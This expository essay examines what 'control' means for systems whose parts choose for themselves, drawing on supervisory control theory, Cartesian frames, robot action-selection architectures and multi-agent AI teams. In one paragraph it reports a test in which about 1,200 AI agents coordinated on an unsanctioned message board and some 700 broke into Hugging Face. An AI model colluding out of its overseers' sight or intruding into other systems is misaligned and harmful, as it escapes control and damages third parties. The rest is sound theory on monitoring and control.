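# Controlling AI Systems Made of Parts That Make Their Own Choices

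## What does it mean to control a system whose parts choose for themselves?

Many systems consist of parts that each choose what to do next. A mobile robot may run several behaviours at once, such as one that steers away from obstacles and another that heads for the charging point. A software project may use a team of AI agents that each pick the next file to edit. Some theories describe the human mind this way too. The designer of such a system cannot dictate every move in advance, but usually still wants the system as a whole to meet certain requirements, such as that the robot must not hit anyone or that the team must not overspend. Control theory (the engineering study of how to make machines and processes behave as required), computer science and philosophy all address this problem, but they use several shared terms, especially "control" and "agent", in different senses.

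A *component*, or part, is a piece of a system that chooses among options by its own process, without the designer fixing each choice. The components and the links between them make up the *whole*. A *system constraint*, or rule, is a condition that the behaviour of the whole must meet whatever the components choose.

A part that chooses for itself is semi-autonomous. It has more than one option, unlike a cogwheel, and its own way of selecting among them, unlike a remote-controlled arm, whose operator chooses. It also acts on information that the designer lacked when building the system. Designers leave the choice to the part for this reason, since if they knew in advance everything the part would come to know, they could build in the right answer. The autonomy is partial because the rest of the system limits which options the part has and what each one leads to.

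In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that a mind arises from many small processes. He called these processes agents, and each can do only something "that needs no mind or thought at all". The word "society" can mislead because, as *Examining the Society of Mind* points out, people are general-purpose, while Minsky's agents are narrow specialists. Each agent has a few possible responses, and the signals it receives determine which one it gives.

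A behaviour-based robot has somewhat more complex parts, called behaviours. Each behaviour reads the sensors and proposes a movement, and another mechanism selects which proposal reaches the motors. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes the wider family of reactive designs, which use hand-written or learned rules to map what a machine perceives directly to an action. They respond quickly but cope badly with tasks that require looking ahead, so engineers often add a slower planning layer. Nowaczyk observes that failures in these hybrids usually come from poor coordination, such as unclear authority between the layers, and not from either layer alone.

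The third case is a team of language-model agents, programs in which a model that has learned to produce text also decides which tool to use next. Often one of them is the *orchestrator*, which divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours the team produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. The experimenters supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, some definitions and 47 results from an earlier project. Beyond the split into lead and helpers, they gave no guidance on how to organise the work. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, so each could act on what others had just finished, information that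 nobody could have had at the start.

In the same experiment, a program called a classifier judged whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran. The classifier acted roughly as a *supervisor*, a mechanism that watches the components and can block some of their moves but cannot choose for them.

People let the parts of a system choose for themselves partly for speed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on shared code without active human intervention. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Another reason is specialisation. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani argues that a single agent loses important details as a large codebase fills the limited amount of text it can hold, and that an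 agent which handles only the data layer writes better database code than one which does everything. A third reason is that agents have local information. An agent deep in one sub-proof has details that might take more work to report upwards than to act on.

More agents are not better in general. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 configurations with matched budgets and attributes the benefit of extra agents to tasks that divide into pieces. On sequential tasks with heavy tool use, extra agents could make results much worse. Agents also need a way to coordinate. Martin recounts that in Anthropic's earlier attempt at the same theorem, the agents at first lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

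The designer also gives up some ability to follow what the system is doing. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the exact figure hardly matters when there are 1,000 agents. Davenport recounts an OpenAI test in which some 1,200 agents, meant to work individually, exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Davenport concludes that the law should forbid large swarms. Martin's team instead gave much of the monitoring to software, so it matters what such monitoring can guarantee.

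### Three meanings of control

The meanings of control are easier to distinguish with an example in which two buying components, A and B, share a budget that covers one purchase. Each can buy or wait, and each sees offers that the designer does not. The rule is that they make at most one purchase between them.

| | B buys | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | two purchases, rule broken | one purchase |
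| **A waits** | one purchase | no purchase |

Neither buyer's purchase breaks the rule by itself. The rule concerns the pair.

"Control" can mean guaranteeing that a system follows a rule. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that treats a system as a source of events, studies this kind of guarantee. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the standard scheme, in which a supervisor can disable some events and has no power over the rest. A rule is "controllable", or more plainly *enforceable*, if the events the supervisor cannot disable can never make the system break it. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that may break down. No supervisor can disable a breakdown, so a rule that forbids breakdowns is not enforceable, however sensible it is.

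For the buyers, a supervisor that observes every order and can block any of them guarantees the rule by blocking each order after the first. It does not decide who buys, or whether anyone does. A supervisor that cannot detect whether A has already bought cannot determine when to block B. Even within this field, controllability has more than one definition. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (2025) compares the standard definition, which concerns sequences of events, with others in the literature. Only two of the others imply it in every context the comparison covers.

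Elsewhere in control theory, control means *steering*. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) gives a definition that goes back to Rudolf Kalman in 1963. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. A rocket is controllable in this sense if some schedule of thrust takes it from its present height and speed to the height and speed the engineer wants. For a network, the practical problem is finding the "driver nodes", a subset of components through which suitable signals can control the state of all the others. A network that can be controlled this way is a *steerable network*.

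In the budget case, steering the system and guaranteeing that it keeps the rule are different abilities. An operator who can set both buyers' choices can bring about any of the four outcomes in the table, including the one that breaks the rule. Kalman's definition also doesn't restrict how the system reaches an outcome, so if sellers give refunds, the operator could pass through two purchases on the way to one and still count as having full control. The supervisor, by contrast, can keep the rule every day for a year but cannot make A buy.

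The remaining meaning belongs to the components themselves, and asks what a single part can bring about. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives it an exact form. List an agent's options as the rows of a table and the possible states of everything else, other agents included, as the columns. Each cell holds the world that results. Write a · e for the result of option a in environment e, and let S be any set of outcomes. Then:

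- the agent can *ensure* S if there is an option a such that, for every e, a · e lies in S;
- the agent can *prevent* S if there is an option a such that, for every e, a · e lies outside S;
- the agent *controls* S if it can do both, having one option that ensures S and another that prevents it.

The same option has to work in every environment, so a lucky guess does not count. In Garrabrant's example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rain or sun. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether the umbrella matches the weather. If the agent sees the weather first, it gains two options, "carry if and only if it rains" and "carry if and only if it is sunny", which give it control over the match. Information therefore adds to what a part controls, which is one reason it is attractive to let parts act on what only they can see.

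Garrabrant then adds a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent now controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any set of outcomes that includes the meteor or ensure any set that excludes it. Whether an agent counts as having control therefore depends heavily on which environments the modeller lists.

By this definition, buyer A controls whether A buys. A can also ensure that the rule holds by waiting. But A cannot break it alone, since B may wait, so A does not control whether the rule holds. An engineer who calls this budget "under control" because a supervisor guards it would not be disagreeing with one who denies that either buyer "controls" it.

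### Are the parts agents at all?

If a system's parts make choices, one might go further and claim that they are agents with aims of their own. A *subagent* is a component that can usefully be described as an agent, with options and aims. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) sees agents made of other agents in many places, such as corporations made of departments and states made of citizens. Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, wants a mathematical theory of this nesting but says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection a single agent. His working test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing beliefs and desires to something helps predict what it does. He applies the same idea to single AI models, in which training may produce one part that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness.

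A reader of the post asked if the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy were aligned, meaning that they had the aims people want them to have. Kulveit replied that he expects the first artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be composite, much as a human mind is. He added that by "top" he does not mean powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, stands one level above its members but has only a little agency. A system can therefore be composite whichever level is stronger.

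The commenter's sharper objection was that a human mind is modelled "very poorly as a composite of multiple agents". The commenter said this idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that although one can describe a mind that way, the description isn't very useful. The commenter expected the same of the first general AI systems. They would have separate components with different capabilities and tendencies, but neither the components nor the tendencies would be much like agents.

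Kulveit's remark about power answered the earlier question but not this one. Someone can agree that a tea society is weaker than its members and still deny that the pieces of a mind resemble members. Both sides seem to judge the description by whether it is useful, so the dispute is at least partly about whether crediting the parts with goals improves predictions of what the whole will do, which is an empirical question. Neither side offers a test of that, and the remark about neuroscientists comes without evidence.

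The answer probably differs from case to case. Minsky's agents are mindless by design, despite their name, so his theory doesn't put little persons inside the head. A team of language models is at the other end of the range, because each member already pursues a task over many steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AI systems exercising "some degree of agency", meaning a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Another commenter under Kulveit's post likewise suggested a spectrum, with humans fairly high on it and mobs, corporations and countries rather lower.

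Agency at one level also does not guarantee agency at another. Another comment on Kulveit's post proposes a toy test in which a decision shows intent if some belief and some set of preferences would make it the uniquely best decision. Suppose two players can each make one of two moves or flip a fair coin to choose between them. If both flip, each player's decision can pass the test, because each may believe that the other's move depends on their own, as it would if the other exploited predictable play. Their joint decision fails the test, because the pair has no opponent to outguess and some definite pair of moves would do at least as well as the coins.

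Even if the objection is right and the parts of a mind or a model have no aims worth mentioning, the meanings of control all still apply. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes its theory as being about what an agent's options are, leaving aside both utilities and what the agent actually does. A valve with two positions gets two rows in the table. Supervisory control likewise needs only events, and steering needs only states. The budget table would look the same if A and B were scripts that placed orders at random.

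Even in the formal sense, a subagent need not have separate aims. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats a sales department as a subagent of its corporation. It also treats an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of the same agent before the commitment, where the only difference is that the later agent has fewer options.

Ignoring the parts' aims can lead to needless restrictions, because a rule that must hold whatever the parts choose must hold even for choices they would never make. If B never buys on a Monday, a supervisor that does not account for this may hold A back on Mondays for no reason.

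The objection does threaten arguments that start from a part's goals. These include the worry that a part might come to pursue a goal at odds with the whole system, which researchers discuss as subsystem alignment, and some of the arguments for governing parts by incentives. A fine restrains buyer B only if the cost affects how B selects, whereas blocking B's orders works whatever B is.

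## How do cognitive architectures decide which part acts?

A supervisor that blocks the second purchase does not decide which buyer makes the first. A cognitive architecture, the overall design of a system that perceives, decides and acts, must settle such questions quickly. Its parts usually share one body, and two behaviours cannot steer the same wheels in different directions. Researchers call the problem of choosing which part acts *action selection*.

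Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* gives the example of a hungry dog that sets off for the kitchen and passes a dropped sandwich. The dog should stop and eat, so it has to keep noticing things unrelated to its route. But if it reconsidered everything at every step, it might never reach the kitchen. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers disagreed about how to build systems that could respond to the unexpected and still finish what they started. Some argued that any hierarchy of control makes a system rigid and slow to react. Others replied that a hierarchy makes choosing feasible because it leaves only a few options to compare at each point.

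### Four ways to settle a conflict

In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the *subsumption architecture*, which stacks complete control loops in layers. The lowest layer might turn a robot away from obstacles, the next make it wander, and a third send it towards distant places. All the layers run all the time, and each consists of small machines that pass messages along wires. At particular wires, a higher layer can suppress a lower layer's message (replace it with its own for a fixed period) or inhibit it (block it). When the higher layer does not interfere, the lower layer's messages get through.

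Subsumption gives the designer a fixed priority at each junction, and the robot can still wander and avoid obstacles if the exploring layer stops sending messages. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles, because a higher layer that sends bad messages can override the avoidance. Safety therefore depends on which wires the upper layers can reach. The priorities can also be hard to determine. Bryson reports in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that Toby Tyrrell, who compared several such mechanisms, rejected subsumption as too ill-defined to count as an architecture for action selection. Its rules allow cycles of priority within a layer, though these seldom occur in practice.

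Pattie Maes's design, from a few years later, replaces fixed priorities with *spreading activation*. Each behaviour has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, a list of facts it would change, and a number called its activation. In every cycle, behaviours gain activation if their conditions hold or if they would achieve a goal, and lose it if they would undo a goal already achieved. A behaviour that cannot run yet, such as "drink from the cup", then passes activation to behaviours that would meet its missing conditions, such as "pick up the cup". A behaviour that can run passes activation to those it would make possible. Each behaviour also reduces the activation of any that would undo its conditions. The system then runs the most active behaviour whose conditions all hold, provided its activation exceeds a threshold. If none qualifies, the threshold drops and the cycle repeats.

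Here the designer can guarantee that a behaviour runs only when the sensors indicate that its conditions hold. The designer can't guarantee which of the eligible behaviours will run, because that depends on how strongly goals are weighted against opportunities and on everything else in the network at that moment. Bryson observes that the design fails to favour acts that satisfy a need, such as eating, over acts that only lead up to them, such as looking for food.

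A *belief-desire-intention* system uses commitments to narrow the choice. It updates its beliefs about the world, generates options that would serve its goals, and discards those that conflict with its intentions, the plans it has already adopted. It then compares the remaining options, adopts one and carries out a step. Some versions let a sufficiently important option through the filter even if that means dropping an earlier plan. The designer can guarantee that the system never holds two plans that it believes to be incompatible, but if those beliefs are wrong, its plans may still conflict. A committed system may also go on pursuing something that has become impossible. Frequent reconsideration helps when the system's surroundings change quickly but mostly wastes time when they don't.

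The remaining scheme, *competition for a shared workspace*, comes from Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes work in parallel, and those with related information form coalitions. The strongest coalition puts its content into a small workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processes. The system then uses that content to select an action in a separate step. The designer can guarantee that every part receives the same content at the same time, but not what the parts will do with it. Which coalitions win can also change over the system's life. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgasson, 2012) describes LIDA, an architecture in this tradition, as having many kinds of learning and an attention mechanism that itself learns.

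The example of the two buyers shows that these mechanisms do little to enforce a rule. Suppose the designer places A above B, so that A's order suppresses B's. If both order at once, only A's order goes out. But if A buys on Monday and the suppression lapses overnight, B can buy on Tuesday, and the pair has broken the rule even though their orders never conflicted. Winner-take-all selection in Maes's network has the same weakness, unless the designer lists "money is left" among each buyer's conditions and A's purchase makes it false. In that case the condition blocks B's purchase, whatever the activation levels. Broadcasting the news of A's purchase helps only if B responds by waiting. Filtering by commitments works better, because a shared plan for A to buy can exclude B's purchase even before A has paid, as long as nothing triggers the override.

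### Listening to every part or to a few

These mechanisms also differ in how many parts influence each decision. Bryson tested whether involving more parts is better, using a simulated world that Tyrrell built for his 1993 doctoral thesis. A small omnivorous animal has to find water and three types of food, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs and passing herds, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life. It usually misperceives anything that is not right next to it. Three variants of the world change how well the animal sees, how well it navigates, and how reliable, demanding and conspicuous its actions are.

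Tyrrell had tried five architectures in this world. He judged one of them, his own extension of a network by Rosenblatt and Payton, nearly optimal. In this network every element computes all the time. Needs pass activation down through intermediate nodes to the bottom nodes, which stand for concrete moves such as a step to the north-east. Only there does the network choose, picking the move with the most activation. It can therefore pick a step that leads both towards water and away from a cat, even if other steps would be better for either purpose alone. Tyrrell called such moves compromise candidates and considered them a main advantage of the design.

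Bryson's own architecture, Edmund, decides earlier. In each cycle it goes down a short list of drives in order of priority, starting with fleeing and then mating, and attends to the first one whose trigger condition holds. A second priority list, belonging to that drive, determines the next step, and the rest of the plan has no influence on that choice. After one brief action, Edmund returns to the top of the first list. Some drives, such as looking around for predators, pause for at least five cycles after they act so that lower-priority ones get a turn. Both designs are hierarchies of a kind and check for danger constantly, but they differ in whether the losing needs still affect the final move.

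Bryson started with an animal that did nothing but pursue mates. It lived less than half a day on average, yet it outscored Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. With the other drives added, Edmund reached about 65% of the score of Tyrrell's design. Bryson then watched the animal step by step and fixed what went wrong. For example, it had often died by freezing in front of cats, so Bryson added a condition to prevent this. A random search over six thresholds, using 4,400 trials, raised the average by a further 25%.

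The table gives the final average number of matings, first with Tyrrell's original food supply and then with much less food.

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's design | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's design, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

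Bryson describes Edmund's results as significantly superior, but the left half of the table only partly supports this. Edmund clearly won in three of the original worlds and clearly lost in the fourth, Variant 3, where running and mating use less energy. It lost there even though Bryson reworked its foraging and its flight from predators with that world in mind. The simple average over the four worlds is 8.5 matings against 8.3, and Bryson found that the overall difference was not significant.

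Tuning also complicates the comparison. Bryson acknowledges that having a published score to beat was an advantage. Her architecture started at 65% of the score of Tyrrell's and overtook it after repairs and a parameter search, so its win was not due to structure alone. The scarce-food worlds are probably a fairer test, since Tyrrell had published no scores for them. Bryson's architecture averaged 8.3 there and Tyrrell's 6.1, a significant difference, although Tyrrell's again won variant 3.

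Edmund also used some compromise. The routine that chose a direction when the animal chased a mate took nearby cliffs and other animals into account, so some of the weighing of needs happened inside a part instead of in the priority list. The experiment is therefore evidence that a good designer can do without compromise *between* parts in a world like this one, but it is weaker evidence that compromise has no value.

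Edmund's simplicity is the more convincing result. Its plan had 26 thresholds, and all but six took one of four standard values. Tyrrell's network had 264 weights, and the 75 that weren't 1 or −1 took 37 different values. Bryson estimates that the designs differ in complexity by roughly a factor of ten. This matters for control because a designer can read Edmund's list and see that fleeing comes before mating whenever the trigger for fleeing fires. To learn the same about Tyrrell's network, the designer would have to work out the activation of every relevant node in every relevant situation. The scores don't directly measure control, since they record average success and neither animal had a rule that it must never break.

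### Can anyone give an autonomous robot a task?

In Tyrrell's world, the designer chose the animal's purpose. Some roboticists want a machine to develop its own goals, in which case a priority list no longer determines what it will do. *Reconciling Autonomy with Utility* (Vernon, 2011) addresses the resulting problem for the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a three- or four-year-old child. Autonomy seems incompatible with outside control, so it is unclear how to get an autonomous robot to perform a prescribed task.

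The incompatibility follows from the strict definition in *Enaction as a Conceptual Framework for Developmental Cognitive Robotics* (Vernon, 2010), which calls a system autonomous if it governs itself entirely and no outside agency controls it. The world can affect such a system only by *perturbing* it, which means triggering a change that the system's own structure determines. An order is also a perturbation, so what a robot does on hearing "pick up the cup" depends on its state at the time.

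The iCub's architecture was a partial attempt to build this. One of its thirteen components represents the robot's motives, and another selects actions based on them. The motives alternate between curiosity, which directs attention to external events, and experimentation, in which the robot tries an action and compares the outcome with what it expected. If the two don't match, the robot switches back to curiosity. No component sets a sequence of tasks. Vernon also planned social motives, which would make the robot attend to a partner's actions as much as to its own, but had not yet implemented them.

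Vernon (2013), in *Navigating the Mazes of Autonomy and Embodiment in Cognitive Systems*, asks how to get a system that sets its own goals to do something useful for others. Vernon's answer is a group of arrangements called adjustable, shared, sliding and subservient autonomy. In all of them, a human sets the goals and the system controls its own behaviour to varying degrees. The human usually handles the high-level functions, but may step in when the robot meets a difficult detail, such as interpreting an image. Stepping in takes time, the human may not know everything that is going on, and the other robots in a team have to keep working together meanwhile. Vernon describes these arrangements as a trade-off between autonomy and the needs of other agents.

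We can use Garrabrant's definition, which requires options that work in every environment, to check whether this restores control. Here the person's options are the things they can say or show to the robot, and the environments include the robot's possible motives. If the robot sets its own goals, a person who holds up a cup may well attract its attention while it is curious, but fail while it is experimenting. The person then has influence, which may be strong and fairly predictable, but no option ensures that the robot picks up the cup.

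A human who sets the robot's goals can control which one it pursues, but can control the result only if the robot is also able to reach that goal in every relevant situation. This control requires the robot to give up autonomy over its goals, so it does not show that a strictly autonomous robot can take orders. The planned social motives would not change that, because a robot that attends closely to people is easier to influence but still acts for its own reasons.

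The paradox is much weaker if autonomy comes in degrees. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, treats autonomy as relative and a matter of degree. Cristiano Castelfranchi, one of the commentators in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), goes further and asks whom a system is autonomous from, and about what. For example, a robot might form its own beliefs and plan its own movements but take its goals from a user. In the same collection, Vassilis Cutsuridis reports that a different control system on the iCub recognised, reached for and grasped several objects in a sequence dictated from outside, "with considerable success", so the difficulty came from one way of organising the robot's goals rather than from the robot itself.

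Even the strict version applies mainly to whoever gives orders to the finished machine. The iCub's designers could have written different motives for it. Vernon also grants that robots with unlimited power and no wear have hardly anything to maintain, which makes their autonomy close to trivial. The designers therefore had a good deal of control over the actual iCub that an operator did not.

A more obedient robot is not always better for its operator. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* considers a robot that receives a command which would harm the mission. The robot could warn the team leader, follow its own plan or comply. Complying is the only option that gives the leader control over what the robot does next, but it is also the one that puts the leader's own goal at risk.

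### Priorities, modules and alarms

In a review of four traditions, including behaviour-based robots and belief-desire-intention systems, Bryson looked for structural features that had survived long use in working systems. The review found each tradition moving towards the same three features: modules, a hierarchy for selecting actions, and a parallel system that monitors the surroundings. Bryson treats this as strong evidence that the features are useful. The evidence is indirect, as Bryson partly concedes, because a useless feature can spread along with the useful ones in a popular architecture. It also concerns what helps engineers build agents that work, so it does not show whether the features help keep those agents within limits.

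Modules, hierarchies and alarm paths seem to depend on one another. Modules simplify design because the engineer can build and test each ability separately. In the version that Huang, Leake and Bryson (2011) describe, each module contains the perception, action and learning for its own tasks, and a separate plan calls on the modules. When there are many modules, something must rank them, and that ranking is hard to specify without a hierarchy. But a hierarchy narrows attention, so the system may overlook a danger unrelated to its current task. It therefore needs an alarm path, which lets an urgent signal interrupt whatever the system is doing. The alarm path can be part of the main selection process, as in Edmund's return to the top of its list, or a separate mechanism that takes precedence over that process.

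An alarm path needs tuning too. The animal in Tyrrell's world often perceived predators that were not there. When Bryson gave these sightings too much priority, the animal kept interrupting what it was doing and mated less. When she gave them too little, it died sooner. No setting avoided both problems, so Bryson had to search for a tolerable compromise.

Timing also limits an alarm. Thórisson and Helgasson point to how much uninterrupted processing a system does before it accepts new information. An alarm that arrives during that processing has to wait, which is why Edmund keeps its actions short. For the two buyers, the alarm would have to interrupt before the second order goes out, because stopping a buyer afterwards does not undo the purchase.

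## What can one part bring about, and what can only the whole?

An alarm that must stop the second order needs an option that works whatever the two buyers do. We can check which parts have such an option using Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, which are tables with a row for each of an agent's options and a column for each possible environment. An agent can ensure a set of outcomes S if some row of its table lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls S if it can do both.

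### Two buyers and one total

Suppose that only the total number of purchases matters, so the possible worlds are 0, 1 and 2. Buyer A then has this frame:

| | B buys | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 2 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 0 |

A can ensure at least one purchase by buying, or at most one by waiting. To prevent "at least one", A would need a row that contains only 0, and to prevent "at most one", a row that contains only 2, but the table has neither. A also cannot ensure or prevent "exactly one", because each row contains a 1 and another number. So A controls nothing about the total, and by symmetry neither does B. A still controls whether A buys, but a total of 1 doesn't show whether A did, since the purchase could be either buyer's.

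To get the frame for the pair, move B's choice from the columns to the rows:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| **Both buy** | 2 |
| **Only A buys** | 1 |
| **Only B buys** | 1 |
| **Neither buys** | 0 |

There is now only one column, so each row determines the total. The pair controls whether there is exactly one purchase, whether there is at most one, and every other fact about the total that isn't already fixed. The buyers and the budget are the same as before, and only the line between agent and environment has moved.

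The pair loses all control over the total if the seller may refuse all orders, because the pair's table then gains a column of zeros, which has the same effect as the meteor in the umbrella example. The pair can still ensure at most one purchase. Control is therefore the wrong requirement for a designer who wants a rule kept, since it includes the ability to break the rule.

Parts that can ensure the rule may still break it. A and B can each ensure at most one purchase by waiting, but both may buy. The system is guaranteed to follow the rule only if the rule holds in every cell of the table, and it fails in the cell where both buy.

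Information can give a single part more power over the total, as it did with the umbrella. If B sees A's order before deciding, B has four options instead of two:

| | A buys | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| **B always buys** | 2 | 1 |
| **B never buys** | 1 | 0 |
| **B buys only if A waits** | 1 | 1 |
| **B buys only if A buys** | 2 | 0 |

The third row ensures exactly one purchase and the fourth prevents it, so B alone now controls that outcome, which previously only A and B together could control. A can still ensure the same things as before.

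*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that an agent cannot control what it observes. In this theory, an agent observes S if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when S is true and the second when S is false. If the agent could also decide whether S is true, it could adopt the policy "make S false if it is true, and true if it is false", which is contradictory. B can base its order on A's only because B has no influence over what A does.

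### Triggers and vetoes

The way choices combine matters as much as the choices themselves. Suppose two people each have a button for starting a machine. An engineer can wire the buttons so that either one starts it, or so that it starts only if both people press. With three people, the engineer could require two of them to press.

| Wiring | Can one person ensure a start? | Can one person prevent a start? | Who controls it? |
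|---|---|---|---|
| **Either press suffices** | yes | no | the pair |
| **Both must press** | no | yes | the pair |
| **Two of three must press** | no | no | any two people |

In the first arrangement any one person can activate the machine, and in the second any one person can prevent it from being activated. No individual controls the machine in any of these arrangements. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to activate the machine by mistake or to fail to activate it when needed. An emergency stop should work when anyone presses it, while a dangerous machine should probably start only if everyone agrees.

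The choice between giving each agent a trigger and giving each a veto matters more as the number of agents grows. If any of 1,000 agents can trigger an action alone, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If each has a veto instead, the same error rate gives about a 63% chance that the group fails to act when it should.

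A designer cannot give one part a trigger and another a veto over the same outcome. *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames* shows that if one agent can ensure an outcome and a second can prevent it, no possible world remains for the two of them together, because if both used those options at once, the outcome would have to both happen and not happen. So if a system appears to have both a trigger and a veto, something else must settle the conflict, and at least one of the two parts has less power than its designer thought. Two independent parts can therefore never both control the same thing.

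The question of what a group can guarantee is older than Cartesian frames. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took the notion of an alpha-effective coalition, a group of players that can guarantee an outcome in a given set, from social choice theory (the study of collective decisions). In Pauly's logic, ⟨C⟩φ means "coalition C can guarantee φ", and *A Logic of Inability* (2026) adds the explicit condition that this holds however the agents outside C act. For the buyers, ⟨{A}⟩(at most one purchase) is true and ⟨{A}⟩(exactly one purchase) is false, but ⟨{A, B}⟩(exactly one purchase) is true.

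These statements concern a single step, in which everyone chooses independently and the choices together determine the next state. The models in *Beyond Ability* (2026) therefore have a separate list for each state of what each coalition can enforce, and these lists can differ a great deal. For example, B controls nothing about the total before anyone has bought, but once A has bought, B alone controls whether the total reaches two. A mechanism that blocks moves over time therefore has to track the system's state.

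### Fewer options, or a share in the choice

Garrabrant's two kinds of subagent, the agent that has made a commitment and the member of a larger group, look quite different. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* argues that they are best seen as special cases of one concept, partly because one short definition covers both. Roughly, a subagent plays a game whose outcome helps decide what the larger agent does. The shared definition is mathematically convenient, but a designer has to handle the two relationships differently.

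An *additive* subagent is the same agent with fewer options. The environments and the outcomes stay as they were, and some rows disappear. If A commits to waiting, A's table shrinks to the row "1, 0", and A can no longer ensure a purchase. But the commitment also removes a column from B's table, which now looks like this:

| | A waits |
|---|---|
| **B buys** | 1 |
| **B waits** | 0 |

B now controls whether there is a purchase. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the general result that removing environments never takes away anything an agent could ensure or control, and may add to it. A limit on one part can therefore give the other parts new powers.

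Committing A to wait removes the cell that broke the rule, so the designer needs no supervisor. But A then cannot buy even when A alone sees the best offer. The designer has in effect chosen the buyer in advance, without the information the parts would have had, which was the reason for letting them choose.

A *multiplicative* subagent is a member of a team. Let x be the member's choice, y the choices of the other members, z the state of the world outside the team, and f(x, y, z) the result. The team's table has a row for each pair (x, y) and a column for each z. The member's table has a row for each x and a column for each pair (y, z), because the other members are part of its environment.

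With a team, the designer can change what combinations of choices lead to without changing any member's options. For example, if a supervisor blocks the second order, the total when both buyers order is 1 instead of 2. Every cell then satisfies the rule, and each buyer can still respond to good offers. The supervised budget has the same structure as the button that either person can press, since one order is enough to cause a purchase and a second changes nothing. Each buyer can now ensure exactly one purchase, which neither could do before, but neither can ensure that its own order goes through.

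The two relationships can also occur together, and every subagent in Garrabrant's sense is at most two steps from the larger agent. For example, a group of children who could play baseball or football may commit to baseball, leaving itself fewer options. Alice, who plays one position, is then a member of that team.

A subagent can be as powerful as the agent it belongs to. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* describes a team, Alice and Bob, that must pick cake or pie. Alice leads, so she can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. As a member, she is a subagent of the team, whose options are cake and pie. But if she commits to not delegating, her options are also cake and pie, and her table of choices and outcomes is identical to the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. Similarly, when an orchestrator can decide everything itself, delegating may save time or improve the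 decision, but it doesn't add to what the orchestrator and its helpers can bring about.

A larger agent's options also depend on whether it directs all the agents it combines or chooses between them. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a mining robot and a drilling robot, each with an override that lets an AI take over its decisions. If the AI takes over both at once, it has the options of a team. If it can take over only one, it has to pick which robot to direct, much as a winner-take-all mechanism picks one behaviour to drive a robot's wheels.

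*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that, apart from a degenerate case, an AI that chooses which of two agents to use can ensure an outcome only if at least one of those agents could ensure it. Garrabrant originally claimed the same for control, but Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments. For example, suppose one device can reliably close a valve but only sometimes open it, and another can reliably open it but only sometimes close it. Neither device controls the valve, because neither can reliably do both. An agent that can choose between the devices does control it, because it can use the first to close the valve and the second to open it.

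As a team, the two buyers can ensure exactly one purchase. Neither could ensure this alone, so a mechanism that merely selected one buyer's frame could not ensure it either.

### What the tables leave out

A frame lists only an agent's options, so it can leave out the fact that a choice is predictable. Suppose everyone knows that B always buys. In practice, A then decides whether the total reaches two, but A's table still has a column in which B waits, so in the frame A still controls nothing about the total. The modeller can delete that column. This mirrors a commitment, except that a commitment binds the agent that makes it, while deleting a column only records an assumption about B. If B ever waits, any conclusion that depended on the deletion may fail.

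Frames also leave out probabilities. Every column counts fully, however unlikely it is. This suits a rule that must never fail but is too strict for many ordinary purposes. For example, the pair of buyers would lose all control over the total even if the seller refused orders only once in a million years.

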